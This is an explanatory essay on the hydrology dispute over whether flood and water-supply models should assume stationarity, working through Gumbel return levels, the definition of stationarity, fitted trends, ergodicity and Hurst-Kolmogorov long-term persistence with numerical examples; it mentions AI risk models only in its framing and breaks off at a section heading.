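# "Stationarity is immortal": the case against fitted trends in hydrology, and whether it applies to AI risk models

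## The claim that stationarity is dead, and the reply

Stationarity is the assumption, used in most flood and water-supply planning, that the probabilities of high and low flows stay the same from one decade to the next. Formally, a stochastic process, which is a mathematical model that assigns a random variable to each moment, is stationary if a shift in time leaves all its joint probability distributions unchanged. In *Stationarity is dead*, a two-page article published in *Science* in 2008, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues told water planners to give up the assumption because human-caused climate change was altering the behaviour of rivers. Several hydrologists objected. Two of them, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, replied in 2014 with *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, subtitled "Stationarity is Immortal!"

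The practical question is whether a planner with a short record that shows signs of change will forecast better by fitting a trend to it or by holding the statistics constant and allowing for more uncertainty. The same question applies to some models of AI risk, because they make the rate or severity of harm depend on how capable AI systems are, and the record of AI capability is far shorter than the records for most rivers.

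### From a flood record to a design flood

An engineer who has to size a levee starts from a record of river flow and takes from it the largest flow of each year. Fifty years of measurement give fifty numbers. The engineer then fits a probability distribution to them. One of the simplest in use, the Gumbel distribution, gives the probability that a year's largest flow stays below x as

G(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)).

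The location parameter μ sets the distribution's position on the scale of flows, and the scale parameter σ sets its spread. More general versions add a third parameter for the heaviness of the upper tail.

The engineer uses the fitted curve to find a return level, the flow that a year's largest flow exceeds with a stated probability. For the 1-in-100-year flood that probability is 1%, so the engineer solves G(x) = 0.99 and gets x = μ + 4.6σ. If the fit gave μ = 500 and σ = 100 cubic metres per second, for example, the 1-in-100-year flood would be 960 cubic metres per second.

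If the years are independent, the chance that a fifty-year record contains no 1-in-100-year flood is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 61%. The return level is therefore often higher than any flood on record, and the engineer has to extrapolate to it from smaller floods. This extrapolation makes sense only if past and future floods all come from the same distribution. UK practice relies on this assumption for extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges, according to a government review, *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*. Mean sea level is the only variable that UK practitioners do not routinely treat as stationary.

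A nonstationary version lets at least one parameter change. The simplest choice is a straight line for the location parameter:

μ(t) = a + bt.

If t = 0 is the last year of the record, a = 500 and b = 2, floods grow by 2 cubic metres per second each year. The 1-in-100-year flood is still 960 today, but in fifty years it will be 1,060. A levee built for 960 will then have about a 2.7% chance, or 1 in 37, of being overtopped each year. A modeller can also make μ depend on a covariate, a measured quantity such as the urban share of the river basin, instead of time.

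Adding a trend means estimating a third number from the same fifty values. An error of 1 in b looks small within the record, but it shifts the design flood fifty years ahead by 50 cubic metres per second, and the shift grows with the length of the forecast.

### What the 2008 article claimed

Milly and colleagues described stationarity as the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". They granted that it had never been strictly true, because dams, drainage works, changes in land cover and slow swings in the oceans all alter floods. But planners had tools to adjust for known disturbances within a basin, and had generally taken natural variation to be small enough to ignore. Milly and colleagues argued that climate change has wider effects. Warmer air holds and carries more water, which raises precipitation, and possibly flood risk, in the regions where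 winds bring that moisture together. The dry subtropical belt also appears to be spreading towards the poles and reducing runoff at its edges. They thought stationarity could not be revived, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time and the oceans warm slowly, so warming will very likely continue even under aggressive cuts in emissions.

The seven authors also wanted to influence policy. The world was spending over 500 billion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades. In May 2007 the US Senate had rejected an amendment that would have required the Army Corps of Engineers to use the best available climate science in planning its projects.

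"Stationarity Is Dead" also addressed the reasons others in the field had given for waiting. They had argued that rivers had not been shown to have left the range of natural variability, that the margins engineers already added for short records gave some protection against small changes in climate, and that climate projections seemed too weak to act on. In reply, the paper cited recent evidence that climate models could reproduce past changes in runoff, and a global pattern of trends in annual streamflow that was unlikely to have come from natural variability alone. However, annual streamflow is the total water a river carries in a year, and a levee has to hold back the peak. The paper conceded that attempts to detect a recent change in global flood frequency had been "equivocal". Its case about floods rested more on physics and projections than on flood records.

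"Stationarity Is Dead" proposed that hydrologists replace stationary models with nonstationary probability models, whose parameters would combine historical measurements, evidence of floods from before the instrumental record, and the projections of several climate models under several emissions scenarios. Water managers would use these models to weigh costs and risks, much as the Harvard Water Program of the 1950s had taught them to do with stationary ones. The paper also called for finer-grained climate simulations of the next 25 to 50 years, more training, and unbroken river records. It did not propose fitting a straight line to fifty annual floods and extending it, the practice that much of the later criticism concerns.

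The phrase spread well beyond that programme, to ecologists, conservation scientists and legal scholars. In the conference talk *In defence of stationarity*, Koutsoyiannis (2013) counted 1,130 papers containing "Stationarity is dead" and one containing "Stationarity is alive". The count doesn't separate papers that endorse the slogan from those that attack it, so it measures how widely the phrase was used rather than how many papers agreed with it. In 2014, one of the short essays in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* nominated stationarity.

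### The critics, and the answer of 2015

Doubts about the evidence came early. The blogger jfleck (2009), in *If Stationarity Dies, How Will We Know?*, drew attention to a study by Gabriele Villarini and colleagues, who ran statistical tests on the yearly flood peaks of 50 US rivers and concluded that it was "easier to proclaim the demise of stationarity of flood peaks than to prove it". Robert Hirsch co-wrote the *Science* article, and his own example in Hirsch (2011), *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management*, gave very mixed results for annual floods, with some strong clusters of rising trends and one strong cluster of falling ones.

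Another of the seven, Lettenmaier, said the argument would be familiar to anyone who had lived through the 1970s dispute over the Hurst phenomenon, the tendency of wet and dry spells to last longer than they would if each year were independent of the one before. The modern term is long-term persistence, meaning dependence that fades so slowly that high and low spells last for decades or longer. Most of the critics based their arguments on it.

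Lins and Cohn (2011) argued in *Stationarity* that persistence makes it hard to infer much from existing records, and that in this situation "humility may be more important than physics". They thought a simple model with well-understood flaws might be better than a sophisticated one whose fit to reality nobody can check.

Koutsoyiannis, a hydrologist at the National Technical University of Athens, argued in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty* (2011) that nobody can claim nonstationarity without knowing in deterministic terms how the statistics will evolve, particularly in the future. Using the Athens water supply as one example, he also argued that trend models and classical stationary models both understate uncertainty, and that a stationary model with long-term persistence does better.

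Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, called the announced death "premature". He pointed out that hydrologists had known for more than four decades that stationary processes with long memory produce short series that look nonstationary. The 2008 discussion had made little use of this fact.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015, online 2014) complained in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* that hydrologists had turned "nonstationarity" into a synonym for "change". Their Google Scholar search for the slogan that stationarity is dead returned 1,350 papers as of March 2014. They accepted nonstationary models when the change is predictable, as with a planned dam or water withdrawal.

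Montanari and Koutsoyiannis then wrote the "immortal" paper of 2014, in which they treat the choice between a stationary and a nonstationary model as one of model selection. They argue that a correct trend removes bias from the forecast but an extra parameter adds variance, so the engineer should use whichever model gives the better design estimate. They add that any nonstationary model leaves residuals, the part of the data that the trend does not explain, which the modeller has to treat as stationary.

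In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reviewed the main nonstationary tools and found that the added uncertainty of a more complex model can defeat the purpose of using one. They recommended that practitioners keep stationary models and allow for possible persistence when estimating uncertainty.

*On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015), written by the original team and two others, replied in the same year. It agreed with much of the criticism, accepting that a model of a river needs a stationary random part, that extra parameters increase the variance of estimates, and that climate projections are uncertain samples of possible futures. It also denied that the team had ever suggested that the past record alone could supply the parameters of a nonstationary model. But it still disagreed about what a planner should conclude from a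 failure to find a trend. Physics gives reason to expect a growing change in the water cycle, which may for now be indistinguishable from natural variability, so the error to fear is the type II error, the failure to recognise a trend that exists. The paper asked whether planners should ignore the uncertainty that climate change introduces merely because it is hard to quantify.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari had advised planners without credible predictions to accept stationarity "and larger uncertainty". Milly and colleagues also replied that if the uncertainty is larger in the future than it was in the past, the variance has changed with time, which makes the process nonstationary. This argument works against a critic who thinks the extra uncertainty is new, but it is much weaker against Koutsoyiannis, who had held since 2011 that persistence was there all along and that the classical methods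 had failed to account for it.

The 2015 answer admitted that nobody had found a successor to stationarity. A later review, *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), supported each side in part. It reported trends and step changes in extremes across much of the world and attributed many of them to human activity. It also warned that nonstationary models can increase uncertainty when misapplied to short series, and considered them useful mainly where a physically plausible and predictable driver is at work.

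### The reply as four premises

Put together from these papers, the case against fitted trends runs as follows.

1. **Nonstationarity needs a known function of time.** The statistics of a nonstationary process are, by definition, deterministic functions of time. A modeller who cannot say how they will go on changing has no nonstationary model to forecast with. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari ask for two things before anyone claims such a function: a deductive argument for it, and a check against data that played no part in building the model.
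2. **Persistence imitates trends.** A stationary process with long-term persistence drifts up or down for decades at a time. A short record may catch one such drift, and the drift may later reverse.
3. **Extra parameters cost precision.** A model with a slope has more to estimate from the same data, so its estimates vary more from sample to sample.
4. **Fitted trends therefore forecast worse.** If the slope is partly an accident of the record and is also poorly estimated, a stationary model that allows for persistence should predict the future better than the line does.

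The critics word the last step more cautiously. In a conference abstract, *Risks from dismissing stationarity*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2014) wrote that nonstationary models fitted to data "may have lower predictive capacity" than simpler stationary ones. The caution is right, because the conclusion does not follow from the other premises alone. When a real trend is steep and the record is long, including the trend can reduce prediction error by more than estimating it adds, and whether it does has to be calculated.

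The 2014 paper gives no such numbers. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis argue from definitions and from the general trade-off between bias and variance, and they leave the point about persistence mostly to their other papers. The only figure classifies modelling approaches. The paper includes no split-sample test, which would fit each model to one part of a record and score its forecasts on the rest.

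## What stationary and nonstationary mean

The premise that nonstationarity needs a known function of time rests on a definition from the 1930s. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov introduced the term "stochastic process" in 1931 and used "stationary" for a probability density that does not change with time. His colleague Aleksandr Khinchin gave a formal definition in 1934, which Kolmogorov condensed in 1938. As Montanari and Koutsoyiannis write it, a stochastic process x(t) is stationary if and only if

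F(x(t₁), x(t₂), …, x(tₙ)) = F(x(t₁ + τ), x(t₂ + τ), …, x(tₙ + τ))

for every number n, every choice of times t₁ to tₙ and every shift τ. F is the joint probability distribution of the process at the times listed.

With n = 1, the condition concerns one year at a time. The largest flow of 1960 and the largest flow of 2060 must have the same distribution, and so the same mean, spread and 1-in-100-year flood. With n = 2, it concerns pairs of years, so the chance that 1960 and 1961 both bring high floods must equal the chance that 2060 and 2061 both do. If floods in neighbouring years become more strongly correlated over the decades, the process fails the condition for pairs and is nonstationary, even if every year has the same distribution.

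A process is nonstationary if the condition fails anywhere, which means that the formula for at least one of these distributions contains the date. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari infer that at least one moment of the process (its mean, its variance or a higher one) must then be a deterministic function of time. This inference does not always work, because some heavy-tailed distributions have no moments. But the probability of exceeding a given flow always exists, and in a nonstationary process at least one such probability changes with the date.

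### Models, rivers and records

All the statistics in the definition are ensemble statistics. The physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had the idea of imagining many copies of one system, and the ensemble mean at a given moment is the mean over all of them. A time average is the mean of a single copy over time. The Gumbel distribution used earlier for annual floods, with μ = 500 and σ = 100, has a fixed ensemble mean of about 558 cubic metres per second. The average of a fifty-year record from it is a random quantity that varies from record to record and typically differs from the ensemble mean by about 18 cubic metres per second.

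The terms "stationary" and "nonstationary" apply to models, not to rivers or their flood records. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's conference slides, *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, include a diagram with the physical system, its unique evolution and the one observed series on one side. On the other are the model, its ensemble and as many simulated series as anyone wants to generate. In *A Comment on Stationarity and Nonstationarity*, Koutsoyiannis (2012) compared killing stationarity, an abstract concept, to killing a ghost. He contrasted stationarity with steady flow, because anyone can measure whether the velocity of water in a channel stays constant, but the mean and variance of a stochastic process are not observable.

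A test of a flood record therefore cannot show that the river is nonstationary. It can only show that a particular model, with particular assumptions about how one year depends on another, fits the record badly. The same limit applies to the critics, since a record that passes the test does not show that the river is stationary. The definition is also a weaker objection to the 2008 slogan than they suggest. If the slogan means that stationary models of river flow no longer suit water planning, it is a claim about models, and no definition can refute it.

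### Change inside a stationary process

Much of the critics' complaint is that people take "stationary" to mean "unchanging". Koutsoyiannis built an artificial series in 2011 to show how much a stationary process can change. He drew a level from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, kept it for a random period averaging 50 steps, and then drew another. To these levels he added white noise, a series of independent draws, with standard deviation 0.2. The first 50 terms hover around one value. At step 70 the local average jumps from 1.8 to 3.5, and at step 120 it falls part of the way back. Someone who saw only the first 150 terms might well fit three separate means to them, but over 1,000 terms such jumps are ordinary. The process is stationary because the chance of a jump and the distribution of the next level are the same at every step.

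If a modeller knew the level at every time in advance, only the white noise would remain uncertain, and its variance is 0.04. If the levels are unknown, they add to the uncertainty, and Koutsoyiannis calculated a variance of 0.38 for the whole series, almost ten times as much. That figure comes from a single simulated series. The ensemble variance of the recipe is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so "seven times" would be fairer. A modeller who reads the levels off past data and treats them as known for the future will be far too confident. This is Koutsoyiannis's practical worry about fitted trends, and it applies whether the series is called stationary or nonstationary.

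Montanari and Koutsoyiannis use a simpler example against the suggestion that a process becomes nonstationary when its mean changes at random. Start with Gaussian white noise that has a fixed mean and a standard deviation σ_X. Replace the fixed mean by a second Gaussian white noise Z(t), with mean μ_Z and standard deviation σ_Z. The new process is

Y(t) = Z(t) + σ_X ε(t),

where ε(t) is white noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so Y has mean μ_Z and standard deviation √(σ_X² + σ_Z²). If σ_X is 100 and σ_Z is 50, the standard deviation is 112 in every year. Neither number depends on the date, and Y is stationary. Letting the mean jump about has only produced a wider noise.

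Koutsoyiannis and Montanari write the general case as x = d + v, where v is stationary. Then x is stationary if d is constant and nonstationary if d is a deterministic function of time. If d varies randomly, x is stationary provided that d is itself stationary (and, strictly, that d and v are independent or at least jointly stationary).

### Forecasts that vary with time

Nobody forecasts a river without looking at its recent past. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari call this conditioning, and they write the forecast as

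E[x(t) | x₀, x₁, …, xₙ] = h(t),

the mean of the process at a future time t, given the observations x₀ to xₙ. For a stationary process the plain mean E[x(t)] is one number, but h(t) generally varies with t.

The artificial series shows how. Suppose that the recent observations put the current level at 3.5. Because the recipe gives the levels exponentially distributed lifetimes, the chance that this one survives another k steps is exp(−k/50). If it does not survive, the expected value returns to 2. The forecast is therefore

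h(k) = 2 + 1.5 exp(−k/50),

which starts at 3.5, falls to 2.55 after 50 steps and reaches 2.03 after 200. A planner who used this stationary model would draw a falling curve. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari give the matching practical advice, which is to use the local average and a reduced variance for a short horizon, and the overall average and variance for a long one.

They add that the conditional variance never decreases as the forecast horizon lengthens. That is true for Gaussian processes but not for their own example. About 40 steps ahead, the forecaster cannot tell whether the series will still be near 3.5 or will have dropped back, so the variance is about 0.73, but it later falls and settles at 0.29.

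Conditioning also weakens the objection of Milly and colleagues that larger uncertainty about the future is itself a nonstationarity. Even under a stationary model, forecasts can become less certain for later years, because present observations carry less information about them. But the variance of the forecast, averaged over all possible pasts, cannot exceed the variance of the process. A planner who thinks warming will make floods more uncertain than that needs a nonstationary model.

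### The two conditions

In 2011 Koutsoyiannis asked that claims of nonstationarity have a causal relationship, a quantitative model that gives the change as a function of time, and assurance that the model will apply in the future. The critics' two later conditions grew out of this list. They require that the function of time be deduced and that it be validated on fresh data, a test the 2011 list did not include.

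Deduction here means that the function comes from something other than the record, such as the laws of physics or a known history of urban growth. A line fitted to fifty annual floods is not deduced, since the floods are its only source. The artificial series illustrates the critics' concern. A modeller who has only its first 150 terms cannot tell from their time averages that the ensemble mean was 2 all along.

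This is good advice for forecasters, but it doesn't follow from Khinchin's definition. A process is nonstationary if any of its distributions depends on the date, whether or not anyone knows how. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari take "deterministic function of time" to mean "precisely known and perfectly predictable", which is a much stronger requirement, because a function can be fixed without being known. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis themselves describe the statistics of a process as "typically unknown constants", which hydrologists routinely estimate from data. If a modeller may estimate an unknown mean from the record, the definition gives no reason to forbid estimating an unknown slope. There may be other good reasons not to estimate a slope, because an error in it does more harm the further ahead one looks, but these concern forecast error.

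Read strictly, the demand for deduction would also rule out nearly every hydrological model. In a postscript to the "immortal" paper, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis write that models of complex hydrological systems are "necessarily inductive", whether deterministic or stochastic, because hydrologists have to fit them to data. Even a physical model of an urbanising basin has parameters tuned to past flows. The demand makes sense if it means that a modeller needs some reason beyond the record to expect the change to continue. Models can meet that condition to different degrees, and people can disagree about whether a given model has met it.

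### Unpredictable change that is not stationary

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis go further than asking for evidence. Unpredictable or unknown changes in the statistics of a process, they write, "result in a stationary approach – not a non-stationary one". The random walk is the obvious test. Start at zero and at each step add an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

W(t) = W(t − 1) + σ ε(t), with W(0) = 0.

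Nobody can predict which way the walk will go, and the best forecast of any later value is the present one. The ensemble mean is zero at every step, but the variance after t steps is tσ², so the standard deviation is 5σ after 25 steps and 10σ after 100. The process is nonstationary because its distribution depends on the date. Koutsoyiannis accepts cases like this. In *Climate change impacts on hydrological science*, Koutsoyiannis (2018) calls the running total of a stationary process "obviously nonstationary" and writes its variance as a function of time.

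Taken literally, the sentence in the 2014 paper is true. It is about the statistics of a process, and the variance of a random walk is perfectly predictable even though its level is not. But it does not follow that a change nobody can foresee calls for a stationary model, though a reader would naturally draw that lesson. If Z in the random-mean example is replaced by a random walk, the variance of Y becomes σ_X² + tσ², which grows without limit. The mean moves unpredictably in both versions, but it is pulled back to μ_Z only in the original. A modeller therefore can't tell which version applies just from being unable to predict the movement.

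A trend of unknown direction leads to the same place. Suppose a planner believes that warming is changing floods on a river but has no idea whether it is raising or lowering them. A simple model of that belief is

x(t) = 500 + Bt + 100 ε(t),

where B is a single slope, unknown, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 cubic metre per second per year. The ensemble mean stays at 500. The standard deviation is √(100² + t²), which gives 112 after fifty years and 141 after a hundred. The random-mean example also gave 112, but there it applied in every year, past and future. Here it is the value at one date on a rising curve.

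The planner in the example knows that the statistics are changing but not the shape of the change, and can still set up a nonstationary model by putting a probability distribution on the slope B. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis conclude that someone in this position cannot. Milly and colleagues proposed something close to the planner's model in 2015. They combined a stationary component for the climate without human influence with a climate-change component, which has a deterministic part for the projections and a random part for their errors. The planner has to justify the spread of B, because a careless guess could lead to a levee that is far too high or too low, but setting B to zero needs justification for the same reason.

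A random walk is physically implausible for a river over very long periods, because it will eventually pass below zero and above any flood the basin could produce. Water stores also lose more water through evaporation and outflow as they fill, which pulls them back towards their average. If a store keeps only 95% of its departure from the average at each step, its variance levels off at about 10σ², and the process is stationary once the effect of its starting point has faded. Its variance is 6.6σ² after 10 steps and about 10σ² after 100, compared with 10σ² and 100σ² for the random walk. But a levee lasts for decades, and over decades a random walk may still be a reasonable approximation if the pull is weak. Fifty observations are rarely enough to distinguish a pull of 5% per step from none.

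Another possible defence is Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's claim that a nonstationary process can always be transformed into a stationary one. The steps of a random walk are white noise, and a modeller can estimate σ from them. But a levee has to withstand the level of the river, and if that level follows a random walk, its variance keeps growing.

### Learning from a single record

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari have one more argument against nonstationary models, and it would be decisive if it worked. They call a process ergodic if the time average of any function of it tends to the ensemble mean of that function as the record grows longer:

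lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ g(x(t)) dt = E[g(x(t))].

Ergodicity allows one long record to stand in for the imagined copies. A nonstationary process cannot be ergodic, because when a quantity changes with the date, its time average has no single value to approach. They conclude that assuming nonstationarity "forbids inference from data". Koutsoyiannis (2019), in *Advances in stochastics of hydroclimatic extremes*, accused other researchers of estimating statistics from a time series as if the process were ergodic, and so obtaining results that may contradict the assumption of nonstationarity.

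The argument is right about plain averaging. If the mean flood rises by 2 cubic metres per second each year, the average over fifty years estimates the mean in the middle of the record, about 50 below the mean at the end. But averaging isn't the only way to learn from data. Take

x(t) = α + βt + v(t),

where v(t) is white noise with standard deviation 100. Ordinary regression estimates β from a single record of n years with a standard error of √(12 × 100² / (n(n² − 1))). This is 0.98 for fifty years and 0.35 for a hundred, and it shrinks towards zero as the record grows. The process is nonstationary and not ergodic, and one record is enough to find its slope to any precision, given time. The method works because the noise around the line is stationary and ergodic. The critics themselves insist that every nonstationary model contains such a random part.

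Koutsoyiannis and Montanari use a very similar device in the same paper for a process x(t) = a·u(t), where u is stationary and ergodic and a is a random number that keeps one value for the whole history. Say that a is 1 or 3 with equal probability and u has mean 100. The ensemble mean is 200, but the time average of any one record settles at 100 or 300, so the process is stationary but not ergodic. To keep inference possible, they advise the modeller to fix a at the value it actually took, just as one would fix an unknown slope, and study the resulting process, because a physical system has only one history.

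So nonstationarity does not by itself forbid inference, and hydrologists who fit trends by regression are not contradicting themselves. But regression assumes a straight-line trend, and a record that ends today holds no information about whether the line will continue tomorrow. The standard errors above also assume that the noise is independent from year to year, and they grow considerably if slow fluctuations can be mistaken for a trend. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari have a stronger argument when they say that data alone cannot settle the choice of model.

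### What is about words and what is about forecasts

The 2015 answer of Milly and colleagues begins with a formula of its own:

Z(t) = a(t) + b(t) z(t).

Here z(t) is a stationary process, and a(t) and b(t) are deterministic functions that might depend on human influence on the climate. (They are not the constants a and b of the straight line fitted earlier.) Changing a(t) moves the whole distribution of flows up or down, and changing b(t) makes it wider or narrower. Z is nonstationary whenever either function varies, even though z is stationary. Matalas had written that nonstationarity implies that stationary random components are absent or secondary, but the formula shows that this does not follow.

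Most of the disagreement over the slogans is about which quantity they describe, so both can be true. Milly and colleagues pronounced stationarity dead for quantities such as annual streamflow, which is Z. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis call it immortal because of the leftover variation, z. Milly and colleagues described the question of whether stationarity is therefore alive as "a matter of semantics". Whether a river, as opposed to a model of it, can be called nonstationary is also a question of usage. Milly and colleagues avoid this problem in a longer version of their title, which says that representations of hydrological processes in this century generally need to consider nonstationarity.

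The remaining disagreement is about a(t) and b(t) over the life of a levee or a reservoir. Milly and colleagues have physical reasons for not holding them constant for decades, and think that uncertain climate projections still carry usable information about them. Koutsoyiannis answered in 2011 that climate models give no credible predictions of the future climate and fail to reproduce even its past statistics. The joint paper of 2014 is milder and warns that unreliable projections can add bias as well as variance. Milly and colleagues replied that reliability is a matter of degree, since no model is perfectly reliable even for the effects of urbanisation.

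All of these positions are consistent with Khinchin's definition of stationarity, but none follows from it. Two engineers may agree on the definition, on the stationary noise and on the fifty floods in the earlier example. If one holds a(t) constant and the other extends the fitted line, the first will design for 960 cubic metres per second and the second for 1,060.

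## Long-term persistence and apparent trends

An engineer who designs for 960 cubic metres per second after fifty years of rising floods needs a reason to distrust the rise. Critics of fitted trends point to long-term persistence, which could make the rise a temporary swing. The idea comes from a study of how large dams need to be.

### Hurst's reservoirs

Harold Edwin Hurst spent some sixty years studying the Nile for the Egyptian government. He wanted to know how large a reservoir must be to release the same amount of water every year. If it releases the average flow of the period, the stored volume rises in wet years and falls in dry ones, following the running total of the departures from the average. The reservoir must be able to hold the difference between the highest and lowest values of that total. Dividing this range by the standard deviation of the yearly flows gives the rescaled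 range, which can be compared between rivers of different sizes.

If the years are independent, the rescaled range grows roughly with the square root of the length of the period. Hurst reported in 1951 that in natural records it grew faster, as h^H, where h is the length and H, now called the Hurst coefficient, is above one half. He wrote that random series also produce runs of high or low values, but "their tendency to occur in natural events is greater". H was about 0.73 across his geophysical series, according to Cohn and Lins (2005) in *Nature's style*. Going from ten years to a hundred multiplies the storage by 3.2 if the years are independent and by 5.4 if H is 0.73. Hurst's studies led to the design of the Aswan High Dam, as Sutcliffe, Hurst and colleagues (2015) recount in *Harold Edwin Hurst*.

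Hydrologists argued for more than a decade about what could cause this. *A brief history of long memory* (2014) credits Benoit Mandelbrot with the first stationary model that could explain it, fractional Gaussian noise. Kolmogorov had already proposed the mathematics in 1940 in his work on turbulence, so Koutsoyiannis, Makropoulos and colleagues use the term Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics in *Climate, hydrology, energy, water* (2009).

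### What a hundred years of data are worth

The Hurst-Kolmogorov process is stationary, with the same mean and the same standard deviation σ in every year. Its defining property concerns averages. The standard deviation of the average of n consecutive years is

SD(n) = σ n^(H−1).

With H = 0.5 this is σ/√n, the textbook rule for independent years. With H = 0.8, the average of a hundred years has a standard deviation of 100^(−0.2) σ, or about 0.40σ, while the textbook rule gives 0.10σ. Koutsoyiannis expresses the loss as an effective sample size n′, the number of independent years that would give an equally precise average. Setting σ/√n′ equal to σ n^(H−1) gives

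n′ = n^(2−2H).

For n = 100 and H = 0.8, n′ is about 6.

| H | Standard deviation of a 100-year average | Independent years to which 100 years are equivalent | Independent years to which 50 years are equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10σ | 100 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.25σ | 16 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.40σ | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.63σ | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Averages settle slowly because high years tend to cluster, and it takes a long time for low years to cancel them. At H = 0.8, the correlation is 0.52 between neighbouring years, 0.19 between years a decade apart and 0.08 between years a century apart. In the most common short-memory model, the first-order autoregressive model, AR(1), each year depends directly only on the one before, so a correlation of 0.52 between neighbours shrinks to about 0.001 after ten years. Halving the error of an average takes 32 times as many years at H = 0.8, compared with four times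 as many if the years were independent.

To estimate H, Koutsoyiannis averages a record over blocks of two years, three years and so on, up to a tenth of the record's length. He then plots the standard deviation of the block averages against block length on logarithmic scales. The points fall on a line with slope −0.5 for independent data and H − 1 for a Hurst-Kolmogorov process.

Koutsoyiannis's longest example is the Nilometer record, 663 yearly minimum levels of the Nile from 622 to 1284. *Nonstationarity versus scaling in hydrology* (Koutsoyiannis, 2006) gives a slope of −0.15 for this record, so H is 0.85. Correcting for the method's bias later raised his estimate to 0.89, and 131 years of modern flows at Aswan gave him 0.85. For the Boeoticos Kephisos, a river north of Athens that helps supply the city, H is 0.79.

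### The artificial series again

The artificial series described earlier jumps at step 70 and falls partway back at step 120. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari turn it into a forecasting problem by treating step 150 as the present and the remaining 850 values as the future.

Three separate means fitted to the first 150 values don't help forecast the next 850 steps, although the data seem to support them. The level rises by 1.7 at step 70, and the scatter around it has a standard deviation of 0.2. The level did change, and a test that treats the scatter as independent would put the rise at about 46 standard errors.

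The same series also shows how hard it is to recognise long-term persistence. For blocks of about 100 steps, the standard deviation of the block averages falls with block length at a log-log slope of about −0.25, as it would in a Hurst-Kolmogorov process with H = 0.75. Yet the series has no long-term persistence in the strict sense, because the correlation between values k steps apart is 0.86 exp(−k/50), which is close to zero after 300 steps. Koutsoyiannis reports that random fluctuations on three time scales, such as one year, ten years and a hundred years, are enough to make a series practically indistinguishable from a Hurst-Kolmogorov process. For a record of a century or two, the Hurst-Kolmogorov process is therefore one convenient description among several.

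### Trend tests that allow for persistence

A trend test gives the probability that a series without a trend would produce a slope at least as steep as the observed one. That probability depends on how the tester assumes a trendless series behaves. Cohn and Lins, of the US Geological Survey, simulated trendless series of 100 to 2,000 values, with H from 0.5 to 0.9, and applied four tests that were each supposed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

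Ordinary regression, which assumes independent years, found a significant trend about half the time when H was around 0.85. A test based on the AR(1) model had a false-alarm rate of about 25% when H was 0.9. A standard test that models long-term persistence had a rate close to 15% in some cases, and only a version that Cohn and Lins had adjusted stayed near 5%. Longer records hardly changed these rates. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) similarly found in its own simulations that the AR(1) approximation, which most earlier assessments in climate science had used, usually exaggerates significance strongly.

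Cohn and Lins also argued that the safer tests are only slightly worse at finding a real trend, but they showed this only for series without persistence. Persistence makes a real trend harder to find with any test. In the earlier example, floods rise by 2 cubic metres per second each year, with a standard deviation of 100 around the line. If the years are independent, a fifty-year record gives the slope a standard error of 0.98, and a 5% test detects the trend about 53% of the time. If H is 0.8, the standard error is about 1.8 and a valid test detects the trend about 19% of the time. A planner who relies on such a test will usually miss the trend, which is the type II error that Milly and colleagues feared.

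Cohn and Lins then applied their tests to the average temperature of the northern hemisphere from 1856 to 2002. Every test estimated warming of about 0.005 °C a year. Ordinary regression gave a p-value, the probability of a slope at least that steep if there were no real trend, of 1.8 × 10⁻²⁷, and the AR(1) test gave 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹. But two tests that combined long-term with short-term dependence gave about 7%, which is not significant by the usual standard.

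The 7% came from tests without the adjustment. With long-term persistence alone, the adjusted test gave 0.9%, which most researchers would call significant. Cohn and Lins found the spread "somewhat troubling" and suggested it might be better to admit that significance means nothing for poorly understood systems. They also wrote that the warming might be due to natural dynamics. Their tests give that idea little support, because a p-value of 7% is not evidence that a trend is absent, and the tests use only the temperatures, not what physicists know about greenhouse gases.

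Koutsoyiannis (2006) examined the yearly runoff of the Boeoticos Kephisos, which fell from 1921 onwards. He applied Kendall's test, which compares every pair of years, and found that the later year had lower runoff in about 70% of pairs over a 78-year stretch. If the years were independent, the chance of such a result would be 8.8 × 10⁻⁸.

He objected to that number because the analyst had picked out the falling stretch after looking at the data, and because independence is a poor assumption for a river. So he simulated 100 stationary series of 91 years with H = 0.78 and searched each for the 78-year stretch with the strongest trend. The test statistic varied more than three times as much as the classical formula gives, and the significance level rose to 5.5%, just missing the usual 5% threshold. A slightly lower H could have made the trend significant. Still, most of the apparent evidence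 for a trend had come from assuming independence.

The choice of model also changes how much a planner expects the climate to vary. Koutsoyiannis compared three estimates of the standard deviation of a 30-year average of this river's runoff, which he expressed as a depth of water over the basin:

- Subtracting the fitted trend and treating the rest as independent gives 10.3 mm.
- Keeping the whole record and treating the years as independent gives 12.7 mm.
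- The Hurst-Kolmogorov process gives 36.5 mm.

The trend line makes the future look safest because it "explains" 32% of the yearly variance, but this helps a forecast only if the line continues.

During a seven-year drought that began in the late 1980s, the flow averaged 44% of its earlier level. Koutsoyiannis calculated in 2011 that a ten-year spell as dry as the driest on record should occur about once in 100,000 years if years are independent, but once in 270 years if H = 0.79. However, the 0.79 came from a record that includes the drought, so the calculation shows that the model can accommodate the event, but doesn't show that anyone using the model beforehand would have given the right warning.

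### Estimating H from the same short record

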